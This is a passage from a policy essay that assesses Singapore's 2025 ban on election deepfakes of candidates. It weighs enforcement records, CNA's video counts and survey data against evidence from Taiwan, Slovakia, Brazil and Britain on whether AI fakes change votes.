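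The government had considered banning all political deepfakes during elections, but Teo saw nothing wrong with using AI to improve the background of a campaign video. The narrower rule depends heavily on candidates, who know best what they have said. A candidate who finds a fake declares to the returning officer, who runs the election, that it is false. Candidates who lie in the declaration can lose their seat. The officer's staff then make their own technical assessment, using tools such as AlchemiX, which compares the voice in a suspect video with a real recording of the speaker.

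If the officer agrees, he can order a social network, an internet provider or the person who posted the item to act. Teo expected them to respond within hours. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is S$1 million. Teo promised that the government would tell the public about any orders.

The broadcaster Channel News Asia independently counted 64 AI videos about the election between 14 March and 14 April and 73 in the next five days, all on TikTok, according to The Week's *Surge in AI-generated political videos ahead of Singapore general elections* (2025). The rate rose from two a day to about 15 just as the ban began. The ban probably did not cause the increase, since interest in an election jumps when a government calls one.

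Many of the videos were jokes that dressed politicians as footballers, imperial courtiers or Wonder Woman. CNA thought 11 of the 73 might break the law, or 27 if it counted videos that combined genuine footage of candidates with AI avatars or voiceovers. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong appeared in seven of the 11. The most widely circulated video had more than 70,000 plays.

Singapore's authorities seem not to have issued any order over a deepfake. Elections Department Singapore's (2025) list of press statements up to late June contains only one about a takedown. That statement, the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Joint MHA-ELD Statement on Takedown of Foreign Online Election Advertising* (2025), says a regulator had ordered Meta to block, in Singapore, Facebook posts by three foreigners, including two Malaysian politicians. It came out ten days after the government called the election, so officials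 could act quickly when they wanted to.

The best-known deepfake of the campaign showed a former president, Halimah Yacob, criticising the government. The ban didn't cover the video because she wasn't a candidate, although International IDEA's *Parliamentary Elections, 3 May 2025* describes it as a violation of the new law.

### Deterrence, little demand or little detection?

In a July speech, *Remarks By Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Press Club Awards 2025*, Teo (2025) said that Singapore had not experienced a surge of malicious synthetic content, and that people had mostly used AI for memes, parodies and light-hearted voiceovers. The ban may have deterred people from making serious fakes, but it is also possible that few people wanted to make them or that officials missed them.

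CNA, a national broadcaster, had reported on the 11 videos it identified during the campaign, so a failure of detection can't explain why nothing happened to them. Officials may have decided that the videos were lawful, or no candidate may have asked for action. The platform may also have removed some without an order. The government dealt with suspected fake accounts similarly. *MDDI's Response to PQ on Content Removal Requests* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, says the ministry made no removal requests over the accounts but worked with Meta, which then acted under its own rules.

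Officials could still have missed more convincing fakes. *Media and Internet Use During General Election 2025* (Soon, Pang and Quek, 2026) surveyed 2,071 citizens in the weeks after the vote, and 64.3% said they had rarely or never come across AI-manipulated content. The researchers considered low abuse and deterrence as explanations, but were more worried that people had not recognised what they saw. About 53% of respondents were confident that they could identify AI-manipulated content. In a test by Singapore's cybersecurity agency, which Teo cited, only one in four people could distinguish deepfakes from legitimate videos.

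The other 36% in the Singapore survey had encountered such content at least sometimes. In Opinium's poll before the British elections of May 2026, where no comparable ban applied, 30% of adults said they had seen political deepfakes or other AI-generated content. The two surveys used different questions and were a year apart, so they don't show that Singapore's ban was useless. But they give no sign that the ban kept AI content away from voters. It wasn't meant to, since most of that content was legal.

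CNA counted 11 realistic fakes of future candidates among the 73 later videos but did not sort the 64 earlier ones in the same way, which makes deterrence harder to judge. If 30 of the earlier videos had been such fakes, for example, the drop would suggest that people had switched to jokes to stay within the law.

Events after the election suggest that some people do want to deceive Singaporeans. By early 2026, YouTube accounts had published nearly 300 AI-generated videos in Chinese that falsely showed Wong in political danger. The government did not issue correction orders under its 2019 law on online falsehoods because YouTube had already removed most of the accounts, according to The Online Citizen's *Govt declines to issue POFMA directions over AI-generated videos targeting PM Wong* (2026). That July, CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026)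 reported about 500 videos with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia. The videos had more than 3 million views in total, an average of roughly 6,000 each.

The election ban was not in force when these videos appeared. It may have deterred such videos in 2025, but the tools had also improved by the time these were made. The small number of cases during the election seems most likely due to low demand, perhaps with some deterrence, but the evidence is too limited to say how much the law contributed.

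A law can also produce no cases because nobody uses its procedure, so an absence of cases doesn't prove that the law deterred deception. Taiwan's 2023 law lets a candidate ask the police to examine a suspected deepfake. If the police confirm it, the candidate can demand that platforms remove it within two days. In *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*, Lin (2026) reports that nobody had reported an election deepfake through this channel in three years, and blames the law's safeguards for making it ineffective.

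### Have deepfakes changed votes?

Even if a ban reduced the number of deepfakes, the benefit would depend on how much harm they do. Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* reports that a research review found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated content directly changed the result of any major 2024 election, including the US presidential election. The review did warn that such content could erode trust in information generally.

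That finding doesn't rule out that fakes may have changed some votes. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it would not detect a fake that swayed half a percent of voters. Researchers also rarely know who saw a fake and how those people would otherwise have voted.

We can put a rough upper limit on how much the Slovak recording of September 2023 affected the vote. Michal Šimečka's party finished second, about 148,000 votes behind Smer. For the recording to have decided that result, it would have had to move about 74,000 people directly from his party to Smer. It had about 143,000 known views on Facebook, Instagram and Telegram, so about half of those views would have had to switch a vote. Many viewers must already have opposed Šimečka, and some will have watched more than once. Even allowing for people who received it through chain emails,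 the recording almost certainly didn't decide who came first, though it may have lost the party some votes.

A related argument is that deception doesn't need AI. Fakes have become easy to make, but getting people to see them is still hard, and a well-known politician with a misleading claim can reach more people than an anonymous account with a perfect fake video. In Singapore's 2023 presidential election, a false claim circulated that the government could trace how individuals had voted. In Britain, Full Fact describes misleading bar charts as a regular feature of campaigns. Another Lupa study found that only 34% of the politicians' statements it had checked over five Brazilian election cycles were completely true, and that campaigns were increasingly using omissions and selective cuts instead of outright lies (O Popular's *Só um terço das falas de políticos checadas se mostram verdadeiras*).

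Based on Lupa's annual figures, if a ban had eliminated all AI fakes in Brazil in 2024 and nobody had replaced them with anything else, Lupa would have had 4.6% fewer items to check. By 2025 the figure was 25%, which considerably weakens the argument that AI hardly matters. IFES's *Brave New Ballot* also warns against treating the limited effects seen in 2024 as a reason to relax, partly because the volume of synthetic content is growing.

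A count of items also treats every falsehood as equally convincing. Teo argued that voters tend to discount gossip about a candidate but are more likely to accept a realistic video of the candidate saying the same thing. If so, replacing a deepfake with a written rumour would still reduce deception. The size of the reduction depends on how much more persuasive the deepfake is, which none of the enforcement records measure.

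Some AI-generated content does harm without changing votes or deceiving anyone. International IDEA's *AI and Information Integrity* (2025), which studied the 2024 elections in Brazil and Mexico, found that demeaning and non-consensual AI content disproportionately targeted women and LGBTQIA+ candidates. A pornographic fake can humiliate a candidate, and perhaps drive her out of politics, even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. A ban could be worth having for that reason alone, but it should then be judged by whether it protects those candidates.

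### One fake about the vote itself

The strongest case for a ban rests on rare events. Suppose a convincing fake announcement that the vote has been postponed reaches 30,000 voters on the evening before a local election. If 2% of them believe it and stay at home, 600 people lose their vote. If three quarters of them support the same candidate, that candidate loses 450 votes and the others lose 150, a net difference of 300. This would be trivial in a national presidential election, but it would change the result of a mayoral race decided by 200 votes.

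People have already tried this kind of deception. Besides the Biden robocall and the Macri and Connolly videos, Soon and colleagues mention an AI-generated message in which a candidate in Pakistan appeared to tell voters to boycott the election. Teo explained to parliament why Singapore's ban covers any fake that some voters could reasonably believe. She said nobody can know in advance how much voting based on a false representation will change an election, so the country should not accept it from even a small group.

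Her argument supports a rule against fakes that could keep people from voting or mislead them about who is standing, but gives less support to a rule against an AI video of a candidate's real policies. Singapore's ban only partly fits the argument, because it covers only fakes that depict candidates. It would not have covered the Macri video, since Macri wasn't standing, and it would not cover a video of a fake election official announcing that the polls had closed.

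Because such fakes are rare, it is also very hard to prove that a ban prevents them. If a serious one appeared in one election out of 20, a country with no ban would still have about a 60% chance of seeing none in ten elections.
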